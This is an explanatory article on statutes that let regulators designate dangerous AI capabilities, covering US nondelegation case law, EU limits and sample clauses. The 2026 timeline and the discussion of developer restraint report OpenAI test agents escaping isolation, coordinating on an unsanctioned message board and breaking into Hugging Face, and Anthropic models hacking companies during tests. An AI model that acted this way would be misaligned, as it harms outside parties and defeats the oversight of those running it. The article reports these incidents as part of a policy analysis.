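# Delegated powers to designate newly dangerous AI capabilities

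## What a designation power is and why AI laws might need one

A designation power is a regulator's legal authority to decide, after a statute has passed, that a thing, a class of things or a firm falls under stricter rules the statute already contains. Such powers are common. In the United States, the Attorney General can add a new drug to the schedules of the Controlled Substances Act, and a council of financial regulators can put a large nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision, both without a vote of Congress. Lawmakers are now considering comparable powers over frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models above a statutory cut-off, often 10^26 training operations.

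### The four parts

A statute that creates a designation power has to specify what the regulator may designate, what it must find before doing so, what procedure it must follow and what effect the designation has.

A regulator may designate a capability, such as writing working attack code for a software flaw without human help. It may also designate a class of models, usually defined by a compute threshold (a legal cut-off based on the number of operations used in training), a single named model, or a developer. This choice determines which models the designation covers. Designating a capability brings every model that has it under the stricter rules, including models from firms the regulator does not know about. If the regulator designates only one model, the next version is not covered until the regulator acts again.

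The trigger is the finding that the statute requires before the regulator may act, for example that a model gives substantial help to people who want to attack a power grid. The procedure covers whom the regulator must consult, whether the public can comment, how soon the decision takes effect and whether it expires. The legal consequence is the stricter regime, which may require developers to test the model, report on it, guard it against theft or, in the most severe case, keep it off the market. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes close to creating a label with no legal consequence, because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" but developers choose whether to take part.

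An agency with a designation power decides who owes duties already set out in the statute, rather than writing new duties itself. Under a licensing law, nobody may release a product until the regulator approves it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would work that way for advanced AI models. Under a designation power, release stays lawful until the regulator makes a finding. Prosecutions and damages suits usually come after somebody has suffered harm, but a designation rests on a judgement about harm that may not have happened yet, so the evidence behind it is especially important. A statute can combine these tools, for example by requiring a licence only for models that the regulator has designated.

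### Statutes, rules and orders

A statute is a law that the legislature passes. In the United States, this normally requires both houses of Congress and the president's signature. An agency makes a rule, or regulation, under authority that a statute gives it, and the rule binds everyone in the class it describes. An order binds a named party based on facts about that party. A regulator would therefore tend to designate a capability by rule and a single model by order. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow emergency orders of this kind, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). An executive order, by contrast, is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot create duties for private firms unless a statute or the Constitution supports it.

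Most US rules go through notice and comment, the ordinary procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and names the legal authority for it. Anyone may comment, typically over a month or two. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones, and then publishes the final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose. By default, the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. A contested rule often takes more than a year from start to finish.

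Firms that dislike the result can sue. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court uses the record the agency had before it to check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and reasonably explained how the facts led to its choice. The judges do not decide whether they would have made the same choice. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The test applies to orders as well as rules, so an AI regulator that designated a model based on poor reasoning could lose in court even if the model was dangerous.

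### April to December 2026

The events of 2026 illustrate the timing problem. Congress already had a bill that would make government reviews of advanced AI systems mandatory, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in September 2025, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

- 7 April: The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to a group of large partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and said it had no plans for a general release.

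- 2 June: The president signed the voluntary scheme of Executive Order 14409.

- 12 June: The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration lifted the controls some weeks later.

- July: OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

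- 23 July: House members introduced two bills on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The latter would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems.

- September: Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September. Twelve days later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

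- 4 December: Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. None was law.

Almost eight months separate the first entry from the last.

### The argument for delegation

An early form of the case for giving a regulator this choice is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group of 24 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They weighed supervisory powers and licensing more than designation as such, and they admitted that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use and would need refining over time. Applied to designation, the argument runs:

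1. Dangerous capabilities arrive unpredictably.
2. Legislatures act too slowly to answer each one with a new law.
3. Developers' own restraint is not enough in the meantime.
4. A regulator can judge the evidence about a new capability.

If all of these hold, a legislature does better to write the strict rules in advance and let a regulator decide when they apply, but each holds only with qualifications.

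#### Unpredictable arrival

The best measurements concern hacking. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly tracks how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster estimate too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

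Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the jump there is less certain. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In the code library curl, which auditors had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. The danger had also been growing before Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models throughout 2025 already had sophisticated cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026.

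A legislature could have named hacking as a danger in 2025, but it could not have known in which month, or at what level of skill, stricter rules ought to begin. The cyber evidence is therefore a better argument for a law that lets a regulator decide when stricter rules begin than for one that lets it choose freely which dangers to cover.

The Hugging Face break-in fits that reading less well. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had managed to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A drafter who had listed individual models' skills a year earlier could easily have left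 out coordination on that scale.

#### Slow legislatures

The 2026 record supports the second premise, at least for Congress. At the growth rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the cyber capabilities it measures would more than triple between 7 April and 4 December.

A designation power cannot resolve the disputes that delay Congress, because Congress has to pass a statute to create one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of consensus and the president's opposition to regulation. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relays a New York Times account of committees quarrelling over jurisdiction. Once created, the power helps with new dangers that emerge later. Even then, delegation saves little time if the regulator must spend a year on notice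 and comment, so the gain depends on a shorter procedure. Some legislatures do pass AI laws themselves. The governor of Illinois, for example, signed a frontier AI safety law on 6 July.

The executive branch has acted quickly without a designation power. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The directive covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company responded by cutting off all its customers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the government's June interventions as a de facto licensing scheme. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that may be too dangerous for general release to anyone. Without a designation power, the government may keep improvising in this way, which is arguably a stronger reason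 to create one than the slowness of Congress.

#### Developers' own restraint

Anthropic's April decision is a counterexample to the third premise, because the company held back a product it could have sold when no law required it to. But Anthropic also warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to using them safely, and one firm's restraint does not stop others from releasing similar products.

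Events in July exposed a different gap, which is that a developer can be cautious about what it releases and still lose control of what it is testing. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and by its own account it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. ARI, which campaigns for regulation, adds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Not all developers defend self-regulation either. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude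 Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

Some critics think it is too late to restrict dangerous capabilities. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries no longer believe anyone can confine powerful hacking capabilities to benign users. The main difficulty is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the agencies are right, this undercuts legal restrictions as much as voluntary ones, because a US regulator cannot recall a file that is already on computers abroad. A designation could still serve the more modest aim of slowing the next model's release and giving defenders time to patch. That delay would have some value, particularly if Epoch AI is right that wide access to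 Mythos-level skill would force everyone to patch much faster.

#### A regulator's ability to judge

Governments have shown that they can test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the institute's own tests found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran extra safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 while the company limited access for about two weeks at the administration's request. But the center's director left in July after three months in the job, and an agency that loses its leadership so quickly will struggle to build up judgement.

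Benchmark scores can mislead regulators. Epoch AI found that commentators who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at scores from an early internal version. Both models also scored so close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks that the results barely distinguished them. A regulator that used those scores to designate models in April could have misjudged how the two compared, even if it acted in good faith.

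Access is the larger problem. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research reconstructed the break-in over six days at OpenAI's premises, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked for the analysis, and after they flagged gaps in the material, it supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, which METR says greatly strengthened the report. A regulator could not count on such cooperation from a firm it was about to restrict. The fourth premise looks sound only where the statute also gives the regulator the right to inspect models and records and the staff to do so.

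### Regulating the developer instead

The main rival approach is to regulate large AI developers as firms, much as financial regulation covers banks, instead of trying to pick out dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

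Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case with the weakness of compute thresholds. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in computing costs. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better results by computing for longer when it answers a question, along with o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Training compute is also hard to count. States could differ on whether the total includes computation spent on generating synthetic training data or on a failed training run. They could also differ on whether, if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, the next model built on that design is covered too.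 Firms would have reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

They think that letting a regulator update the threshold would not fix it, because a number that tracks danger poorly will still do so however often the regulator revises it. They see more promise in triggers based directly on dangerous properties, but doubt that lawmakers can write such triggers yet. In mid-2025 experts still disagreed about what those properties were and how to measure them. The properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous capability brings a firm under stricter rules, the firm has a reason not to look for one.

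A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and legislators without technical training can follow it. Rules for the whole company can also cover problems that rules for a single model miss, such as stolen research secrets, disloyal employees and risks that arise only when several models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked in 2025 whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models was less dangerous than one large model because each had taken less compute to train. The break-in a year later involved many agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, during the company's own test. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered it.

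They consider two objections. The first is that firms might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such manoeuvres, and that evasion would be easy to spot in an industry where so few firms could meet the threshold. The second, harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well below any spending threshold. They concede that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those firms.

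This is a strong argument against a power that only lets an agency move a compute threshold. It has lost some force against designation by capability since 2025, at least for hacking, which the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI have both now measured. It has not weakened for something like a tendency to deceive. Firms might also still avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, but lawmakers could address this by borrowing from the entity-based approach. They could require every developer above a spending threshold to test its models and report the results, whatever they are, and use designation only to decide which findings bring stricter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some room for this, accepting in a footnote that it might be reasonable to impose requirements on any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, as long as lawmakers define the trigger cautiously.

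## How much a legislature may delegate

Constitutional law partly determines how cautiously lawmakers must define a trigger. Article I of the US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. But Congress has left decisions to the executive branch since 1789, when it let the president write the regulations for paying pensions to wounded soldiers of the Revolutionary War. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Courts would therefore probably uphold a power to designate AI capabilities, though a carelessly defined trigger could change that, and several justices have shown interest in a stricter rule. The doctrine applies only to Congress, while state legislatures are bound by their own constitutions, some of which limit delegation more strictly.

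### The intelligible principle

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). An importer objected to a law that let the president adjust customs duties to even out differences between American and foreign production costs. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges now check whether the statute sets out the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, clearly enough for a court or the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed.

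Both delegations that the Court struck down in 1935 were in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court voted eight to one against a section that let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. Congress had defined the oil and the penalty but had given the president no criterion for deciding whether to impose the ban. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court unanimously rejected the president's power to approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries with little guidance beyond the general aim of economic recovery. *Panama Refining* is the more relevant warning for AI, because a statute could spell out every duty in the stricter regime and still have the same flaw if it let an official impose those duties without first making a finding.

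In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a standard that looks vague, reversing a lower court that had found it too open. None of the nine justices would have struck it down. The standard, in the Clean Air Act, tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Justice Antonin Scalia took "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary. He wrote that Congress must give more guidance as it hands over more power. An agency needs very little to define "country elevators", which store grain, but much more to write rules that affect the whole economy. He also ruled that an agency cannot cure a statute that lacks guidance by promising to use its power narrowly, because choosing the limit is the decision Congress had to make. On this reasoning, an AI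 regulator could not cure a trigger that lacks guidance by publishing careful guidelines.

Coglianese (2019) argues that the decisions from *Schechter* to *Whitman* are more coherent than critics think if one counts every limit a statute places on an agency's authority, not only the principle it states. If he is right, drafters can partly make up for a general trigger by narrowing the firms covered or the duties that follow.

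The Court came closest to abandoning the test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register, and Congress left the attorney general to apply that requirement to roughly 500,000 people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, read it as requiring the attorney general to register those people as soon as feasible, which left him little to decide. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote, but the magazine Reason reported that he also offered to support rethinking the Court's broader approach if a majority ever wanted to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part because he had not yet joined the Court when it heard the case.

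In dissent, Gorsuch (2019), in *Gundy v. United States*, objected that Congress had let the nation's chief prosecutor write his own criminal code. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him. As the legal news site SCOTUSblog summarises his alternative, Congress could delegate in only three situations:

- It has settled the policy and leaves the executive to "fill up the details".
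- It has written the rule and makes its application depend on facts that the executive finds.
- The matter already falls partly within the executive's own powers, as foreign affairs do.

The old test is still the law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six Supreme Court justices upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect from telecommunications companies whatever was "sufficient" to pay for the programme. Kagan, this time writing for a majority, held that the word sets a maximum as well as a minimum.

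The challengers also objected that Congress had let the FCC redraw its own mandate by describing the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the agency would redefine as technology advanced. Kagan replied that the list of services could change because Congress had fixed the criteria, which required a service to be widely used, affordable and essential to education, health or safety. A statute that let a regulator add dangerous AI capabilities as they appeared, under criteria fixed by Congress, would have the same structure.

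The FCC's statute depended on a favorable reading by the Court, however. Congress had told the agency to "consider" the criteria, and for almost two decades the FCC had taken this to mean that a service need not meet every one. Kagan read them as mandatory, in part because courts should give a statute a constitutional reading if they can. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, called this rewriting the law. Kagan also declined to rule on two clauses that let the FCC pay for "advanced" and "additional" services. Someone drafting an AI statute who did not want to depend on a favorable reading would write "must find" instead of "shall consider", and would leave out any catch-all for other capabilities the regulator thinks dangerous.

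The 2025 vote does not show how many justices would adopt Gorsuch's stricter test, because the challengers never asked for it. Gorsuch argued that the FCC's power failed even the existing test, since Congress had set neither a tax rate nor a cap. Roberts joined Gorsuch's opinion in 2019 but Kagan's in 2025. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, describes Kavanaugh as retreating from his earlier sympathy for a stronger doctrine. Kavanaugh wrote separately that Congress creates a different constitutional problem when it gives broad powers to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot remove at will. Congress would avoid that objection by giving the power to designate dangerous AI capabilities to a cabinet department.

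The Supreme Court turned away another challenge to delegation on 22 June 2026, when it declined to hear *RMS of Georgia v. EPA* (docket 25-1079), according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)* (2026). The case concerned a 2020 law that phases down certain planet-warming refrigerants through tradable allowances. A Georgia refrigerant company argued that Congress had given the EPA no direction on which firms should receive most of the allowances, but a federal appeals court ruled for the EPA in August 2025. The Supreme Court's refusal sets no precedent, so later challengers can still make the argument. Mountain States Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for property rights and free enterprise, had urged the justices to stop lower courts from piecing together a principle from a statute's context and history. Drafters can protect an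 AI law against that argument fairly easily by putting the criteria for using a power in the clause that grants it.

### *Touby* and the designer drugs

The closest precedent to an AI designation power concerns drugs. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the government typically needed 6 to 12 months to add a newly identified drug to the schedules. Traffickers meanwhile sold "designer drugs", which differed slightly in chemistry from controlled drugs but had similar effects. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general temporarily control a drug through a faster procedure when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general delegated the power to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which used it in 1987 against 4-methylaminorex, sold as Euphoria. While that order was in force, agents searched the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby and found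 a working drug laboratory. The Toubys appealed their convictions for making the drug and conspiring to make it.

In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Toubys conceded that the drug law's phrase "imminent hazard" was an intelligible principle. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for all nine justices of the Supreme Court, thought they could hardly have argued otherwise, since the Court had already accepted phrases such as "excessive profits" and the "public interest". The Toubys' better argument was that Congress must be more specific when breaking a regulation is a crime. O'Connor found the precedents unclear on this and left the question open, because she thought the drug law would pass even a stricter test.

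She relied on the number of separate restrictions in the statute. Besides finding an imminent hazard, the attorney general had to consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope, duration and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. He had to give public notice and consider any comments from the health secretary. To put a drug in the strictest schedule, he also had to find that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

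The Toubys also complained that one official could both outlaw a drug and prosecute the people who made it. O'Connor answered that the separation of powers governs how authority is divided among the three branches, not how Congress distributes it within one branch. She also upheld the attorney general's transfer of the power to outlaw drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, because the Act let him delegate any of his functions within his department.

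The hardest issue was a clause providing that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review". If an intelligible principle is meant to let courts check that an agency has obeyed Congress, barring review seems to defeat that purpose. O'Connor read the clause as postponing review for 18 months at most, since courts could review the permanent order that would normally follow. In the meantime, anyone facing charges could contest the temporary order as a defence, as the government accepted. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote that this defence was essential to his vote because of how criminal law can affect a person's liberty.

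Much of this would help an AI statute. "Imminent hazard to the public safety" would very likely count as an intelligible principle for AI models too, and Congress could let the same department designate a model and enforce the rules against its developer. The problem is similar because a developer can release a slightly different model, much as a chemist can alter a molecule.

The drug factors transfer less well to AI. Two of the three that O'Connor listed concern abuse that has already happened, and a newly discovered AI capability may have no such history. Congress would have to substitute forward-looking factors, such as results from controlled tests, which would restrain the regulator less because they leave more to its judgement. An order against a popular AI model could also disrupt millions of lawful users, whereas a temporary drug order reaches one substance, which for the strictest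 schedule must have no accepted medical use. Under *Whitman*, a court might therefore want more guidance from Congress for AI orders.

*Touby*'s reasoning on judicial review is the least safe part of the decision to copy. If a developer could challenge an order only as a defence in enforcement proceedings, it would have to break the order first and risk the penalty. Letting the regulator renew temporary orders indefinitely would also weaken Justice O'Connor's point that Congress had merely postponed review. A safer statute would let the developer sue immediately while the order stays in force, so that the regulator could still act quickly and the statute would not rely on *Touby*.

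A law modelled on the drug statute might satisfy even the stricter test. Gorsuch suggested in *Gundy* that one could read *Touby* as a case about fact-finding, because the attorney general mostly had to establish whether a drug met conditions Congress had set.

### Why an express grant is safer

An agency that lacks a designation power may look for one in an older law, as the Commerce Department arguably did when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June. Judges may then decide that Congress never gave the agency that power. Under the major questions doctrine, they presume that Congress reserves decisions of vast economic or political significance for itself unless it has clearly authorised an agency to make them. The Supreme Court has relied on this reasoning to stop the EPA from forcing a nationwide move away from coal, the Education Department from cancelling $430 billion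 of student debt, and the federal workplace-safety agency from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.

Declaring an emergency does not reliably change the outcome. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Court did not rule on the nondelegation doctrine.

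The six agreed on the result but not on all the reasoning. Roberts, with Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. He contrasted the president's claim, which had no limit on amount or duration, with the laws in which Congress had delegated power over tariffs. Those laws mention duties by name, usually require an investigation first and often contain caps, in one case 15% for no more than 150 days. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the 1977 Act was enough to decide the case. Gorsuch warned in a concurrence that a win for the president could have let a later president put tariffs on petrol cars to fight climate change, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*.

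A president who used the same Act to stop the release of an AI model would have somewhat better wording to rely on, because the Act does mention blocking and prohibiting transactions. But the threat must come mainly from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A model that an American company builds and sells to American customers fits that description badly. Officials might still win some justices' votes by calling the matter one of national security. Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, believes the major questions doctrine does not apply in that field. Roberts rejected that argument as applied to tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone, but left more room for it where other powers are involved.

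The Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes a stretched reading even riskier. For forty years, a precedent called *Chevron* had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Court accepted that Congress may expressly leave a term for an agency to define or apply, and a court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. If an AI law covered any capability that "the Secretary finds" to meet stated criteria, most of the technical judgement would rest with the regulator. A judge would decide the question independently if the regulator instead had to argue that a model's weights are a "munition" under a much older statute.

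If Congress words an express grant broadly to satisfy the major questions doctrine, it may weaken the statute against a nondelegation challenge. Broader wording makes the regulator's authority clearer but gives less guidance on how to use it. Roberts's tariff examples suggest that Congress can satisfy both doctrines by naming the power plainly and attaching limits and procedures to it.

### Outside auditors and industry standards

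Several AI proposals would rely on licensed private auditors, sometimes called independent verification organisations, or on technical standards that industry bodies write. A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits the authority such bodies may hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, by agreement with miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

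*Consumers' Research* extended this approach. A private company estimates what the FCC's fund will cost. Its board is drawn largely from firms and groups that have a stake in the subsidies. The challengers said the agency rubber-stamped the company's figures. Kagan replied that it was enough that the figures had no effect until the FCC approved them, however readily it did so. Jackson joined her opinion but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

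The law is less settled on how far a legislature may delegate enforcement to a private body. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a conflict between appeals courts over a private authority that polices doping and safety in horse racing. The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without prior approval from its government supervisor, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit found this unconstitutional, reasoning that FTC review at the end of the process comes too late to make the authority subordinate. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law because the FTC can review sanctions and could use its own rules to tighten control. Petitions asking the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict were pending on 8 September 2026, and the outcome is relevant to drafters of AI legislation.

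Under either view, a private auditor may test a model and recommend a designation. A clause would be much riskier if it designated a model automatically whenever the model failed an audit, or if it let the auditor impose fines. Similarly, a regulator can review a particular edition of an industry standard and adopt it as a rule, but if the statute bound developers to every future edition, the standards body could change the law without the regulator's agreement. If the largest AI companies controlled that body, smaller competitors would have a complaint much like the one that succeeded in *Carter Coal*.

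### The European limits

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law empower the European Commission to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements" by delegated act. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and only the legislature may decide the essential elements. The law can also let the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, revoke the power or block an individual act. The US Congress cannot reserve the same veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house may not veto an executive decision. Congress can therefore overturn a designation only by passing another law.

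The EU's Court of Justice has treated political choices and serious interference with fundamental rights as essential matters, which the legislature must decide. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), it annulled a Council measure that let guards patrolling the EU's sea borders stop and search ships and detain the people on board. By the same reasoning, the legislature would have to decide whether a regulator may take AI models off the market at all, while the Commission could probably adjust a technical indicator used to identify those models.

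A delegated act must also comply with the law that authorizes it. The Commission once based energy labels for vacuum cleaners on tests with empty dust containers, although the underlying directive required information about energy consumption during use. Dyson sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the rules in 2018. A developer could bring a similar case if the Commission classified AI models using a benchmark that bore little relation to their real use.

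EU law is stricter about delegation to bodies outside the EU's main institutions. This approach began with *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which an Italian steel company contested a levy calculated by private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the European Coal and Steel Community. The Court of Justice held that the Community's executive could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy.

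The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the emergency powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA could ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed securities and hope to buy them back at a lower price. The Court upheld the power because the legislature had confined it closely. ESMA could act only against a threat to the markets or to financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national regulators had failed to deal with it adequately. It had to consult the EU's systemic-risk board, weigh listed factors and review each measure at least every three months. These restrictions limited ESMA's discretion much as the findings required by the drug law limited the attorney general's in *Touby*. An EU agency with emergency powers over AI models would need similar restrictions. The existing AI Office is part of the Commission,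 so *Meroni* is less of an obstacle to giving it such powers.

### Three sample clauses

Suppose that Congress has already written the stricter regime and needs only a clause to say when it applies. Three versions might read:

1. "The Secretary may designate any AI model that the Secretary considers an unacceptable risk to the public."
2. "The Secretary may designate an AI capability on finding that it substantially helps people to cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure. In making the finding, the Secretary must consider the results of controlled tests, how much the capability adds to existing tools, the severity of the likely harm and the strength of existing safeguards."
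3. "The Secretary may designate any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations."

The "unacceptable risk" clause could survive the current test if Congress had included detailed findings and purposes, because courts have upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" by drawing meaning from the rest of the statute. Without such findings and purposes, the clause would be in real danger, because it could reach a large part of the economy and a judge would have almost nothing against which to check the Secretary's opinion. The clause would fail Gorsuch's test because how much risk the public should accept is a policy choice, and Congress would not have made it.

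The clause with listed factors should pass the current test comfortably. It names the harms, ties the finding to evidence and resembles the law in *Touby*. The result under the stricter test is harder to predict. Whether a model helps an attacker is a question of fact, but "substantially" is partly a matter of judgement, and Gorsuch complained in *Consumers' Research* that weighing unlike factors against one another gives an agency no real direction. The word "may" also lets the Secretary find the danger and still do nothing. Congress could make the clause more likely to pass by turning each factor into a required finding and replacing "may" with "must", but the regulator would then have less discretion in borderline cases.

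The numerical clause defines which models are eligible but gives the Secretary no basis for choosing among them, even though it looks the most precise. Kagan made the same point in *Consumers' Research* with an imaginary law that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, a limit too high to restrain the agency. Under the current test, a court would have to find a policy to guide the choice elsewhere in the statute, and it probably could if Congress had stated a clear purpose. Under the stricter test, the clause would probably fail for the same reason the oil ban failed in *Panama Refining*.

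Changing "may designate any" to "must designate every" would fix this defect, because the Secretary would then only have to establish how much computation a developer had used. That version would pass both tests, but it would not cover a small model with a dangerous capability, however strong the evidence. Congress could let the Secretary change the computation threshold by rule, but it would then have to state what the new threshold must achieve.

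## Defining the danger that triggers designation

A legally valid trigger can still cover the wrong models. Lawmakers have four main options: a compute threshold, a capability that a regulator measures, a forecast of how much harm a model will do, or a list of factors to weigh. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the think tank Institute for Law & AI treats training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. A trigger based more directly on risk identifies dangerous models more accurately, but it is harder to prove that a model meets it.

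### Compute thresholds

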